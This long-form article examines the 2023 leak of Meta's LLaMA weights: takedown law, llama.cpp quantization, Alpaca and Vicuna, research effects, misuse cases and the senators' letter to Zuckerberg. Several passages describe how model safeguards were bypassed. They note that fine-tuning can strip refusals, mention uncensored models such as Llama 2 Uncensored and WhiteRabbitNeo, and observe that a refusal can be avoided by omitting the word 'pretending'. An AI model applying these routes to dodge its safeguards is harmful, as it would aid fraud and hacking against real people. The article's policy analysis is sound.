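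Meta might have had trouble with a contract claim even against the researcher. Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that are effectively copyright claims, and it can do so even when copyright does not protect the material. US courts disagree about how far this rule goes. In 1996, one appeals court enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts that follow it to uphold non-commercial terms for weights. They think the federal appeals court in New York might not. Meta would also have had to put a figure on its losses from a model it was giving away, and then collect the money from an individual.

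A DMCA notice could get a repository taken offline in a day, so copyright was useful to Meta even though it was probably the company's weakest claim to the weights. Contract and trade secret law provide no similar takedown process. GitHub accepts DMCA notices only for copyright complaints, and a company with any other complaint has to persuade GitHub under a different policy or go to court.

### Where copies remained

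Both websites known to have received Meta's requests complied. Hugging Face removed its copies after about two days. GitHub took down Presser's script, but only 18 days after the post on 4chan, and it appears to have restored the script later. Until the takedown, anyone who ran the script could get all four models in under two hours.

This procedure could not stop the torrents, because downloaders were sharing the files from their own computers, and one complete copy was enough to keep the files available. Meta could ask a website to delete a torrent link, but anyone could repost that short string of text elsewhere.

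The music industry has faced this problem for much longer and has tried pressuring internet providers. In late 2022 record labels won a verdict of about $47 million against the provider Grande Communications for doing too little about customers who repeatedly infringed copyright. Grande argued on appeal that the labels could instead sue the infringers, the makers of torrent software or the sites hosting the material, Plagiarism Today reported. Such pressure is probably harder to apply now. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, which also concerned an internet provider's liability for its customers, gives platforms more room to side with developers over copyright owners, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. Meta would also have needed a valid copyright to apply this kind of pressure.

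The takedowns probably had some effect on people who were only mildly interested, because without the copies on Hugging Face they needed a torrent program or a link to a mirror. Henderson and Lemley note that corporate users may follow terms a court would not enforce, to avoid an expensive lawsuit even if they would win it. A start-up planning to sell a product based on LLaMA therefore had more reason to take Meta's lawyers seriously than an anonymous hobbyist did.

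Meta could have made the weights harder to find by acting sooner. Presser had announced his script to a large audience by 6 March, the day Meta wrote to Hugging Face, yet Meta didn't notify GitHub until two weeks later. Cloudflare was also more useful to contact than GitHub, because it was storing the files. If Cloudflare had removed the mirror in the first few days, people would have had to go back to the slower torrent. The records of takedown requests that the senators sought in June might show whether Meta asked it to.

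## What people did with the leaked weights

At first, the files were of little use to anyone without a powerful computer. Stella Biderman told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, because most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version. Matthew Di Ferrante, who had checked that the leaked files were genuine, was using a machine with four 24 GB graphics processors. Two days after The Verge's article, the smallest model was running on a laptop.

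### Running LLaMA on a laptop

On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a software developer in Bulgaria, published *llama.cpp*, a free program for running the 7B model on a MacBook. He wrote in its notes that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly (Gerganov, 2023).

The program relied on quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At Meta's 16 bits per weight, the 7B model took up about 13 GB, more memory than many laptops had free. At 4 bits, or half a byte, its 6.7 billion weights took up about 3.4 GB.

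Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program has to round the weights. It splits them into groups of 32 and stores a scale for each group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70 and the program chooses steps of 0.10, it stores a weight of 0.23 as 2 and later reads it as 0.20. Nearly every weight is slightly wrong, but each prediction combines billions of them and many of the errors cancel out.

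Each scale was a 32-bit number shared by 32 weights, which added one bit per weight and brought the total to five. At five bits each, 6.7 billion weights need about 4.2 GB. That matches the 4,017 MB reported by Gerganov's program, in which a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes.

Quantization also made the model faster. A computer has to read almost all the weights from memory to produce each token, and on a laptop this is usually the slowest step. Gerganov's sample run took about 55 milliseconds per token, or 18 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

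Gerganov reported that the generated text began coherently but typically got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens. He did not yet know how much quantization contributed to this, and he had just fixed a bug that made the program produce garbage.

Other people quickly got LLaMA working on their own machines. In *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, the developer Simon Willison (simonw, 2023) described running the 7B model overnight and the 13B model the next morning. By 13 March, others had the 7B model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, at 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. These were only demonstrations, since a 200-word answer would have taken about 45 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly two hours on the phone.

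A month after its release, llama.cpp had 19,000 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark), according to Justine (2023), one of its volunteer developers. The volunteers had changed how the program loaded the weights so that the computer no longer kept a second copy in memory. An anonymous 4chan user was one of the main contributors to this change. Justine wrote that the change halved the memory required and that a PC with 32 GB could now comfortably run the 33B model.

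The program did not include weights, so users had to get them elsewhere. Some went through Meta. Justine mentions that many people who had signed up for LLaMA struggled to run it on their own computers. But most hobbyists had no research affiliation to put on Meta's form, and many presumably used leaked copies, although nobody counted how many.

Gerganov might have written something similar without the leak, since he had already adapted Whisper, OpenAI's openly released speech-recognition model, to run on ordinary computers. The leak gave him a large group of people who had LLaMA's weights and wanted to run them. Some of them improved the program, which has long outlasted LLaMA. When Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, Willison (2026) wrote that it was hard to overstate his influence on running models locally.

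### Turning the base model into a chatbot

LLaMA could now run on a laptop, but it still only continued text. Two teams soon fine-tuned it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model made by a Stanford team, and *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023) described a chatbot made by a group from five universities.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
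| Published | 13 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 |
| Starting model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| Training data | 52,000 instructions with answers, generated by an OpenAI model | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared |
| Cost | Under $500 for data and under $100 for training | About $300 for training |
| Judges | The five student authors | GPT-4 |
| Main result | 90 wins to 89 against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 92% of ChatGPT's total score |

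Teaching a base model to follow instructions takes thousands of examples of instructions with good answers, and paying people to write them is expensive. The Stanford team started with 175 human-written examples and had text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, generate more in the same style. Fine-tuning then took three hours on eight processors, or 24 processor-hours, compared with the 82,432 that Meta used to train the 7B model.

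The students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. They made only 179 comparisons, so Alpaca's share of the wins could easily be off by seven percentage points in either direction. The questions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so the near-tie is little evidence about how the models compare on harder work. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

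Vicuna's creators trained it on whole conversations. They raised the maximum length of text it could handle from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 so that it could follow longer exchanges. They kept the cost down by renting spare cloud capacity at a discount.

Vicuna's 92% is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4 scored the chatbots' answers to 80 questions out of 10, and the 92% comes from Vicuna's total of 638 against ChatGPT's 693. But even weak answers scored fairly well. In a separate comparison, the original LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, got 74% of Vicuna's total. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with. A more useful figure is 45%, the share of questions on which GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics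 and code, two of Vicuna's weak points.

Both chatbots had been trained to converse using the output of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using that output to develop competing models. A few hundred dollars of fine-tuning was enough because LLaMA already had a general command of language.

The Stanford team put Alpaca online as a public demo, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark to help others detect its output. They later took the demo down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". By then they had published the 52,000 examples and the method, so anyone with the leaked 7B weights could build a similar chatbot, without any filter, for less than $100. The team had reasoned that publishing would help bad actors as well as researchers, but might also prompt people to work on defences. The senators cited Alpaca in their June letter.

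### Who had approved access

Both university teams probably got LLaMA from Meta itself. Meta had invited academic researchers like them to apply, both teams kept to the non-commercial licence, and the Stanford team asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights of its own.

Meta's licence limited sharing of LLaMA's weights, so Vicuna's developers published only the difference between each of Vicuna's weights and the corresponding LLaMA weight. Users added these differences to their own copy of LLaMA to get Vicuna. The differences were useless without LLaMA, but a leaked copy worked as well as an approved one.

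Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have existed without the leak, as research projects with online demos. The leak let more people run them at home, alter them and share the results. One altered model, GPT4 x Alpaca, appeared in YouTube tutorials on building "uncensored" chatbots. A Meta spokeswoman, Nisha Deo, said the model had been obtained and made public outside the company's approval process.

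### Whether research increased

The best attempt to measure LLaMA's effect on research is *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), by the economist Mahyar Habibi. Over 21 weeks around LLaMA's announcement, Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models with about 4,800 GitHub users who had worked on popular projects unrelated to AI. He excluded Meta's employees.

For each person, Habibi counted weekly contributions on GitHub, such as changes to code, reviews of other people's code and reports of problems. He then expressed each week's count relative to that person's average before the announcement. For example, an increase from 10 contributions a week to 15 was a 50% rise. If the comparison group rose by 10% over the same period, Habibi would attribute the other 40 percentage points to LLaMA. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two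 groups would have changed by the same amount if Meta had not announced the model.

The researchers' activity fell in the first week. Habibi thought this was probably because they were trying out LLaMA instead of working on their existing projects. Activity then climbed for several weeks before levelling off. His main estimate was a rise of 120%, or 134% after allowing for each group's existing trend. The estimates ranged from about 40% to 140% across different methods and time periods.

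The rise was larger among academics (135%) than among industry researchers (89%). When Habibi looked only at code changes in public projects, he found a significant increase among academics but not in industry. Industry researchers may have done more of their new work in private, although the estimate for them was also less precise.

Habibi acknowledged that these results do not firmly establish cause and effect. Language-model researchers were already becoming more active before the announcement, and interest in language models had been growing quickly since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He tried two ways of correcting for the earlier rise in activity and got similar results, but no correction can show what the trend would have been without LLaMA.

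OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, early in the period Habibi measured. He repeated the analysis using daily figures that stopped the day before, and still found a significant increase, though a smaller one. There was also no obvious jump in the daily figures after GPT-4 came out. This makes GPT-4 an unlikely explanation for the whole rise. However, OpenAI had also begun selling API access to ChatGPT's model on 1 March, and ending the data on 13 March doesn't rule out that launch as a cause.

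The way Habibi chose the researchers could also have inflated the estimate. He took them from a list of papers he collected in January 2024, so a programmer who joined their first language-model project in spring 2023 would count as a language-model researcher from the start. That programmer's activity would probably have risen that spring even without LLaMA.

The most basic gap is that Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA, so a researcher who never downloaded it counts the same as one who worked on it every day.

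The study also can't separate the effect of the leak from that of Meta's planned release. Habibi dated the event to 24 February and dropped the following seven days from his main estimates. The leak came on about the eighth day, so nearly everything he counted as "after the release" was also after the leak. The academics in his sample could have applied to Meta for access, and the study has no record of how each of them got the weights, so it can't show how much of the increase would have happened without the leak. At most, it supports the view that the availability of LLaMA's weights, by whatever route, encouraged research.

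Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Martian, argued in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* that laboratories should have to publish small models. They counted about 15,800 citations of the LLaMA paper and more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for safety research. These figures cover two years in which Meta deliberately released several newer versions, so they also cannot show what the leak contributed.

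### The forecasts of spam and phishing

Many people expected criminals to benefit as well. "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote after the leak, in a tweet quoted by The Verge. He called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea." CyberScoop wrote that LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public and that sophisticated users could conceivably misuse it. Willison, who was delighted to have it on his laptop, listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation among the possible harms.

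Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a wave of abuse was coming. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute within days of the leak, they pointed out that models only slightly less capable than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been freely available for years. Experts had predicted a wave of malicious use for those models too, but Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no documented case apart from a research study.

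Kapoor and Narayanan thought it unlikely that criminals were using the models unnoticed, because so many other misuses had come to light. Students had cheated on homework, machine-written stories had swamped a science-fiction magazine, and the news site CNET had published investment advice full of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan did not class these uses as malicious, because the people involved wanted to save time or make money, not to harm the recipient. The uses also did not depend on open weights. OpenAI can't stop students from using ChatGPT to write essays, even though it can train the model to refuse requests for misinformation.

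They also questioned whether cheaper text would help criminals much. They agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of writing lies is not what limits disinformation campaigns. Spam may be similar, because a spammer's main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. More convincing messages would attract more replies from people who later become suspicious and waste the spammer's time.

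This argument is strongest for the first message. Once a victim replies, someone has to keep the conversation going, often for weeks in a romance scam, and a language model could do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation, and Ladish had also predicted personalised attacks. The two sides disagreed more about how soon criminals would use models this way and whether LLaMA would make much difference.

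Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that if reports of malicious use were still "conspicuously absent" after a few months, people should reconsider how serious the risk was. By that standard, the forecast of an imminent wave did badly, because no spam or phishing campaign appears to have been publicly traced to the leaked weights, then or since. Two years later, *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argued that anyone could cheaply fine-tune an open model on a person's writing and use it to impersonate them, for example in phishing. This is close to what Ladish had predicted, but the paper based its case on what the technology made feasible.

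The lack of reports is good evidence against a large and obvious wave of abuse, but much weaker evidence that criminals didn't use LLaMA at all. A phishing email carries no record of which model wrote it, and no company keeps logs of what people do with LLaMA on their own computers. Fraudsters also have much more reason than students or news sites to hide their use of a model.

### Documented and alleged misuse

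Most of the reported cases involve a later model, an older one, or a version that is hard to identify.

#### Sexual chatbots

The clearest case involving LLaMA itself is a chatbot called Allie. Futurism, summarising a Washington Post report from June 2023, described it as a fictional 18-year-old that took part in sexual role-play, including violent scenarios. The AI Incident Database lists the case as alleged (*Incident 578*) and relies only on Futurism's article. Allie's creator, who stayed anonymous, said commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT were too heavily censored for this. He considered text role-play with a computer a safe outlet because no other person was involved.

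Llama 2 did not exist yet, so Allie must have used LLaMA or a model derived from it. A leaked copy is the most likely source, because a hobbyist would have had trouble getting Meta's approval for such a project. Another open model would also have worked, though less convincingly. Futurism noted that people were already using various models for sexual content.

Later cases were more troubling. Chub, an uncensored role-play site, listed characters presented as children. Fortune reported that Chub opened in March 2023 as a place to share scenarios and added its own chat service in July, using Llama 2. According to Fortune (2024), many of the sex chatbots then spreading online also ran on Llama 2. Meta had released that model deliberately, so these services did not need the leaked one.

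#### Criminal services

WormGPT, one of the first widely known language models sold to criminals, appeared in July 2023, when LLaMA had been available on torrents for four months. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that WormGPT's creator had reportedly built it on GPT-J, the older model that Kapoor and Narayanan had mentioned.

WormGPT does not fully support either side of the March debate. Someone did turn an open model into a criminal product, and sooner than a sceptic might have expected. But the seller seems to have built it without LLaMA, which suggests that criminals did not need the leak, although the account of how it was built comes partly from the seller. The case is also weak evidence of how well WormGPT worked, since a seller only has to persuade buyers.

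Criminals later had better models to choose from. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes their interest in Llama 2 Uncensored, a version of Llama 2 without its trained-in refusals, and WhiteRabbitNeo, a model that readily writes hacking tools. The company's security researchers got Llama 2 Uncensored to write a phishing email, which shows what the model would do but not how many criminals used it or whether anyone fell for the results. The researchers noted that larger models, which generally work better, need more computing power than many users have.

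#### Dating profiles

In their June letter, the senators said people had already used LLaMA to generate Tinder profiles and automate conversations. The date again suggests that the model was LLaMA or one of its derivatives. Such messages can deceive the people who receive them, but writing them doesn't take an especially capable or unrestricted model. ChatGPT could produce friendly small talk, and a programmer could have connected OpenAI's API to a dating account. LLaMA's main advantage was that OpenAI could not see the messages or close the programmer's API account.

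#### Military research

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at People's Liberation Army institutes, had built a tool called ChatBIT for military questions and intelligence work. They had fine-tuned an early 13B version of Meta's model. Both LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size, so it is unclear whether the tool had any connection with the leak. Meta's licence for LLaMA prohibited military use, so even an approved download would not have made the project legitimate.

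The researchers could have used another model. By 2024, Chinese companies including Alibaba had published capable open models that were also better at Chinese. Meta dismissed the model in the report as outdated. If the tool did use the leaked weights, the leak probably saved its developers some effort but gave them little they could not have found elsewhere.

### Whether other models would have filled the gap

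People who think the leak did little harm often argue that it only gave the public earlier access to this kind of model, since comparable ones soon appeared anyway. Their usual example is Falcon, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2023. Falcon performed about as well as LLaMA, and anyone could download it.

Falcon came out almost three months after the leak, so someone who wanted to misuse LLaMA in March could not have used Falcon instead. By the time Falcon came out, Gerganov had LLaMA running on laptops, thousands of people had followed llama.cpp, and developers had a method for turning a base model into a chatbot for a few hundred dollars.

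It's also unclear whether the institute would have released Falcon in the same way if LLaMA had stayed with approved researchers. The institute began training Falcon in late 2022, before the leak, but decided to publish the weights later, after people had seen from LLaMA how much attention an open model could attract. If the leak influenced that decision, Falcon is poor evidence of what would have happened without the leak.

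Older models are a better comparison for crude misuse. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions two that were already open, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, and GPT-J had been available since 2021. GPT-J has six billion weights, slightly fewer than the smallest LLaMA, so it would have fitted on a laptop after the same kind of quantization. A spammer who wanted large amounts of passable English could have used one of these models before the leak. WormGPT's seller apparently chose GPT-J even after LLaMA was available.

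The comparison works less well for tasks that need a more capable model, such as holding a long conversation with a fraud victim. The older models were noticeably worse at following a conversation. ChatGPT was good at it, but it refused some requests and OpenAI monitored it for abuse. For a few months, LLaMA and its derivatives were the best option for someone who wanted a capable chatbot without supervision. The leak is most likely to have added to the risk in tasks like these, where misuse would also have been hardest to detect.

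If Falcon and other open models would soon have let criminals do the same things, the same would have been true for hobbyists and researchers. Someone who dismisses the harms of the leak for that reason can't fairly credit it with all of llama.cpp's success. The harms and benefits differ mainly in what people did with the extra months the leak gave them. Developers worked in public and built software that is still in use.

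## The senators' letter to Mark Zuckerberg

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, two senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask what Meta had done to prevent it. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, wrote on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). Blumenthal was its chair and Hawley its ranking member, the most senior senator from the minority party.

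### The May hearing and the force of a letter

Three weeks earlier, on 16 May, the subcommittee had held a hearing on rules for AI. Blumenthal opened it with a recording in which software trained on his Senate speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Tech Policy Press's record of the hearing, he said it would have been frightening if ChatGPT had endorsed Ukraine's surrender instead. He also raised disinformation, housing discrimination, voice-cloning fraud and job losses. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

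Two of the witnesses proposed different kinds of regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above a capability threshold. If that threshold were low enough, Meta might have needed permission before giving anyone LLaMA's weights. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so the law would deal with a person who used LLaMA for fraud.

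*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the press release from Hawley's office, presented the letter as a follow-up to this hearing. The letter was a request, despite the word "demand" in the press release's title. A Senate committee can subpoena a company's documents, but two senators cannot compel a company to produce them by letter, and Meta faced no penalty for missing their deadline. An invitation to testify is not binding either. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Altman declined Hawley's invitation to a hearing in September 2026, which went ahead without him.

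A company may still have good reasons to answer such a letter. Blumenthal and Hawley reminded Zuckerberg that Congress was considering AI legislation and that Meta was already under a consent decree (a binding settlement) with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

### The senators' case for and against open models

Before criticizing Meta, Blumenthal and Hawley gave a fairly generous account of open models. They wrote that open-source software and data could be "an extraordinary resource for furthering science". If outsiders have the whole model, more people can look for its weaknesses and fix them. They can also do research that is harder with closed systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The senators also worried that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies would stifle competition and entrench the largest technology firms.

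At another hearing in July, Hawley said that AI controlled by one, two or three corporations would be "the true nightmare". Open weights are one of the few things that counter this concentration of control, but they also remove the control that the senators wanted developers to keep. The senators acknowledged both concerns in their letter but did not propose how to weigh them.

The senators' argument against open models mostly concerned what happens after release. The developer of a centralised model can update it and respond to abuse, whereas an open model, the senators wrote, "will always be available to bad actors". They conceded that people had also misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and obscene material involving children, but claimed that closed models were easier to control, "at least at this stage of technology's development".

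That claim is right, but it applies better to a fully open release than to what Meta did. The senators called LLaMA open source and its distribution "unrestrained and permissive", although they had already explained that Meta offered it to approved researchers. They also asked Meta how it had vetted those researchers, so they evidently did not know how permissive the process had been.

### The charge that Meta "should have known"

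The senators' most serious accusation was that, given how little protection there was, Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have anticipated abuse.

The first half of this is well supported. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the previous year under a similar arrangement, and Solaiman had written in the month LLaMA was released that gating downloadable models was technically unreliable. The senators used neither point, and mentioned Stable Diffusion only because people had made violent and sexual images with it. Meta had also foreseen misuse in general terms, since its announcement gave preventing misuse as a reason for restricting access.

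A company can expect a leak and still release a model if it believes that the harm would be small or the research worth the risk. The senators concluded from Meta's published paper and model card that the company appeared to have made no "meaningful risk assessment". Their first question asked for any unpublished assessments.

The senators also hinted that Meta had not minded losing control of the model. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their opening sentence. They later wrote that Meta had described the release as a leak, while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had said open models were key to the company's commercial success. They cited no source for either statement. In the remarks reporters quoted in March, Meta had avoided the word "leak" and said only that some people had tried to circumvent its approval process.

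LeCun's enthusiasm for open models is weak evidence that Meta wanted this model to leak. Within days, the company asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and it later sent GitHub a copyright notice, which would be odd behaviour if it had welcomed the leak. It would also have been easier to publish the weights openly, as Meta did with Llama 2. Carelessness is a much better explanation than a deliberate release, and the senators' letter would have been stronger if it had accused Meta only of carelessness.

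### The fraudulent plea for money

The senators compared LLaMA with ChatGPT to show how little Meta had done to restrict its model. In their example, a user asks for a note "pretending to be someone's son" who is in trouble and needs money. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse on ethical grounds, while LLaMA would produce the note. They added that LLaMA would give answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

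The letter gives no details of the test, such as which size of LLaMA produced the note or how many attempts it took. These details matter because LLaMA was a base model and might have continued the request with a list of similar requests instead of answering it. A user would get better results by typing the first line of the son's message and letting the model continue. The senators may have seen the output of a fine-tuned version such as Alpaca.

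Still, the result is believable, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests. The comparison does show that anyone who downloaded the weights got a program that would help with a scam if it could.

ChatGPT's base model would probably have written the note too, so the senators' comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT does not show that Meta left out a safeguard that base models normally have. GPT-J and BLOOM, which were already public, had not been trained to refuse requests either. A fraudster who wanted a model without refusals could already use one of them, so comparing LLaMA with those two would have shown more about what the leak added.

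Training LLaMA to refuse harmful requests might not have prevented the problem either. Refusals would have stopped casual users, but anyone willing to spend a few hundred dollars could probably have removed them by fine-tuning the model.

The note is also a poor measure of danger. Most people could write one in a few minutes, and ChatGPT would very likely have written nearly the same text for a user who left out the word "pretending" and asked for a message from a son to his parents. If so, the refusal depends on whether the user admits to the deception.

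The difference would be greater for someone who wanted thousands of these notes, each with the victim's name and family details. OpenAI could notice such an account and close it, but Meta could not cut off someone who already had the weights. The senators made this general point elsewhere in the letter, and it is a stronger argument than their example.

### Checking the other examples

Several of the letter's factual claims are less accurate than they look.

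The senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". Their footnote cites an article in the magazine Fast Company, but its headline gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic, not the share of pornographic deepfakes that feature women. The figure also covers videos, while the senators' sentence is about Stable Diffusion, which made still images. Their concern was reasonable, since people did use Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women.

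The letter also gave an incomplete reason for Stanford's withdrawal of its chatbot Alpaca. The senators attributed it to incorrect information and troubling responses, but the headline in their own footnote also mentions rising costs. More importantly, Stanford withdrew only the online demonstration, while the training data and the method stayed public. The letter described Alpaca simply as "taken down", which made the problem sound solved. Mentioning what stayed public would have supported the senators' argument that nobody can recall an open model.

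The senators claimed that people had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations. They cited a Vice article with a more cautious headline, about people "trying" to improve their matches.

Finally, the senators wrote that LLaMA differed from earlier public models in its size and sophistication. They were right that it was more capable, which was the more important part of the claim, but wrong about its size. The largest LLaMA has 65 billion parameters, while BLOOM, an earlier public model, has 176 billion.

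### The nine questions

Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta to answer by 15 June, nine days later. Some of their nine numbered questions had several parts. By subject, they asked about:

- Preparation for the release (questions 1 and 3). The senators wanted to know whether Meta had assessed the chance and consequences of a leak, how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used or considered, and whom it had consulted. They also asked what it had done in training to prevent fraud, self-harm and cybercrime.
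- Meta's response to the leak (questions 2 and 4). These covered attempts to limit the damage and to track misuse, including fraud and spam aimed at Meta's own users. The senators requested copies of takedown notices and asked what the company had learned and changed.
- Future releases (questions 5, 6 and 7). The senators asked whether Meta had considered an API or a sandbox, and when it thought researchers needed the full model. They asked if it had a rule for withholding models above a certain size or level of capability. They also wanted a public document like the system card for GPT-4, in which OpenAI described the model's risks and its tests.
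- Personal data (questions 8 and 9). The senators asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, and when it used such data for AI research generally.

Meta had already published partial answers to two of the senators' questions. Its paper listed LLaMA's training sources, none of which was a Meta service, and the model card stated that LLaMA had not been trained with human feedback, as ChatGPT had.

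The questions about vetting were the most useful, because only Meta could answer them. The public evidence of how strictly it checked applicants is mostly anecdotes from people who said they got access easily. If Meta had disclosed how many researchers it approved, outsiders could also have judged how likely a leak was from the start. The question about withholding models would have been the hardest for Meta, because it would have had to say in advance what kind of model it would not release.

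### The critics

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked several experts about the letter that week. Everyone it quoted either defended open models or distrusted the motives of people who wanted to restrict them, so its article is useful for understanding the objections but not for judging expert opinion as a whole.

Two of them ran companies with a stake in the matter. Vipul Ved Prakash was co-founder and chief executive of Together, whose RedPajama project had recreated LLaMA's training data to build open models. William Falcon, who is not connected to the Falcon model, was chief executive of Lightning AI and had created PyTorch Lightning, an open-source tool for training models. Christopher Manning directed the Stanford AI Lab, and Adam Thierer analysed innovation policy at the R Street Institute, a think tank.

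Manning acknowledged that people could use LLaMA for spam and disinformation, and wanted the government and researchers to develop rules and norms for large models. But he did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk". LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and he thought it was not dramatically bigger than the models open-source groups had already released.

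Size is a poor guide here, as LLaMA-13B's results against GPT-3 had shown. Manning was also mainly comparing LLaMA with the best closed models, which OpenAI and others were monitoring, while the senators were comparing it with what the public could previously run without supervision. By the senators' standard, LLaMA was a considerable advance. Manning's estimate of the danger has nonetheless proved fairly accurate, as no large wave of abuse appears to have come from the leak.

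He also argued, much as Montgomery had at the hearing, that it is often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. The senators would presumably reply that a government has to find the people misusing a model before it can punish them, and nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer. This is a serious problem for crimes that leave little trace, but less so for scams, where the police can track the payments whether or not a machine wrote the message.

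Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, disputed the letter's warning about spam. He said spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. The senators gave no evidence that spammers would adopt the model, writing only that this was "easy to imagine". But they also mentioned fraud and obscene material involving children, where the cost of producing each message matters less.

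Prakash added that programming languages can also be used maliciously and that society does not restrict them. But someone who wants to write malicious software has to know how to program, whereas a capable enough model could do some of the programming for them, which weakens the analogy. LLaMA was not very good at this, so the comparison fit it better than it would fit a stronger model.

Prakash's last complaint was that fear of AI would hand control of the technology to a few companies. The senators had said much the same in their defence of open source, but they disagreed with him over whether avoiding that danger justified accepting the other dangers.

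Thierer was more concerned with the letter's purpose than its arguments. He called it a "nasty gram", meant to make Meta reconsider its position without formal regulation, and expected lawmakers to put pressure next on companies that hosted open models. The senators did not openly threaten Meta or ask it to stop releasing models. But they mentioned the consent decree, which had little to do with LLaMA, most likely to remind Meta of the government's power over it. If they meant to intimidate the company, they failed, since Meta released Llama 2 much more openly six weeks later.

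Falcon said it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now", though he did not want to feed conspiracy theories. Steven Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, went further, suggesting that Microsoft, acting through OpenAI, feared open models as it had once feared the free operating system Linux. They had some grounds for suspicion. Altman had recommended licensing to the same subcommittee three weeks before the letter, and the senators presented OpenAI as the better example on both refusals and documentation. But the senators also criticised the misuse of ChatGPT and the limits that closed systems place on research. Neither Falcon nor Weber offered evidence of coordination.

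Falcon's better question was what the US government could do about models from abroad. The United Arab Emirates had just backed the release of a model, also called Falcon, that he and Manning both considered better than LLaMA. The senators did not address foreign models, and nothing they asked of Meta would have affected them.

### Meta's silence and the July hearing

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat. At a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research".

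It is unclear whether Meta ever answered the nine questions. Companies sometimes reply to senators privately or send staff to brief them, so the lack of a public reply does not prove that Meta ignored the letter. Blumenthal did not mention a reply when he brought up the letter seven weeks later.

At a hearing on 25 July, one week after the release of Llama 2, LLaMA came up by name only near the end, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Blumenthal told the witnesses that Meta had released the first version without thinking much about the risks, and that it "was leaked or it was somehow made known". He said Meta had documented its safety work more fully for Llama 2, but that business decisions seemed to be driving the company's agenda. He then asked the witnesses about open models in general.

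Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher at the University of Montreal, had already urged the government to stop companies releasing more large pretrained models. He had supported open source throughout his career, but thought a small minority of programs were too dangerous to publish. He wanted the government to define which models were dangerous, because each company would otherwise use its own definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared careless release to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. He said that if a customer made a bomb, the seller should bear some of the liability, even if it had put a warning on the packet.

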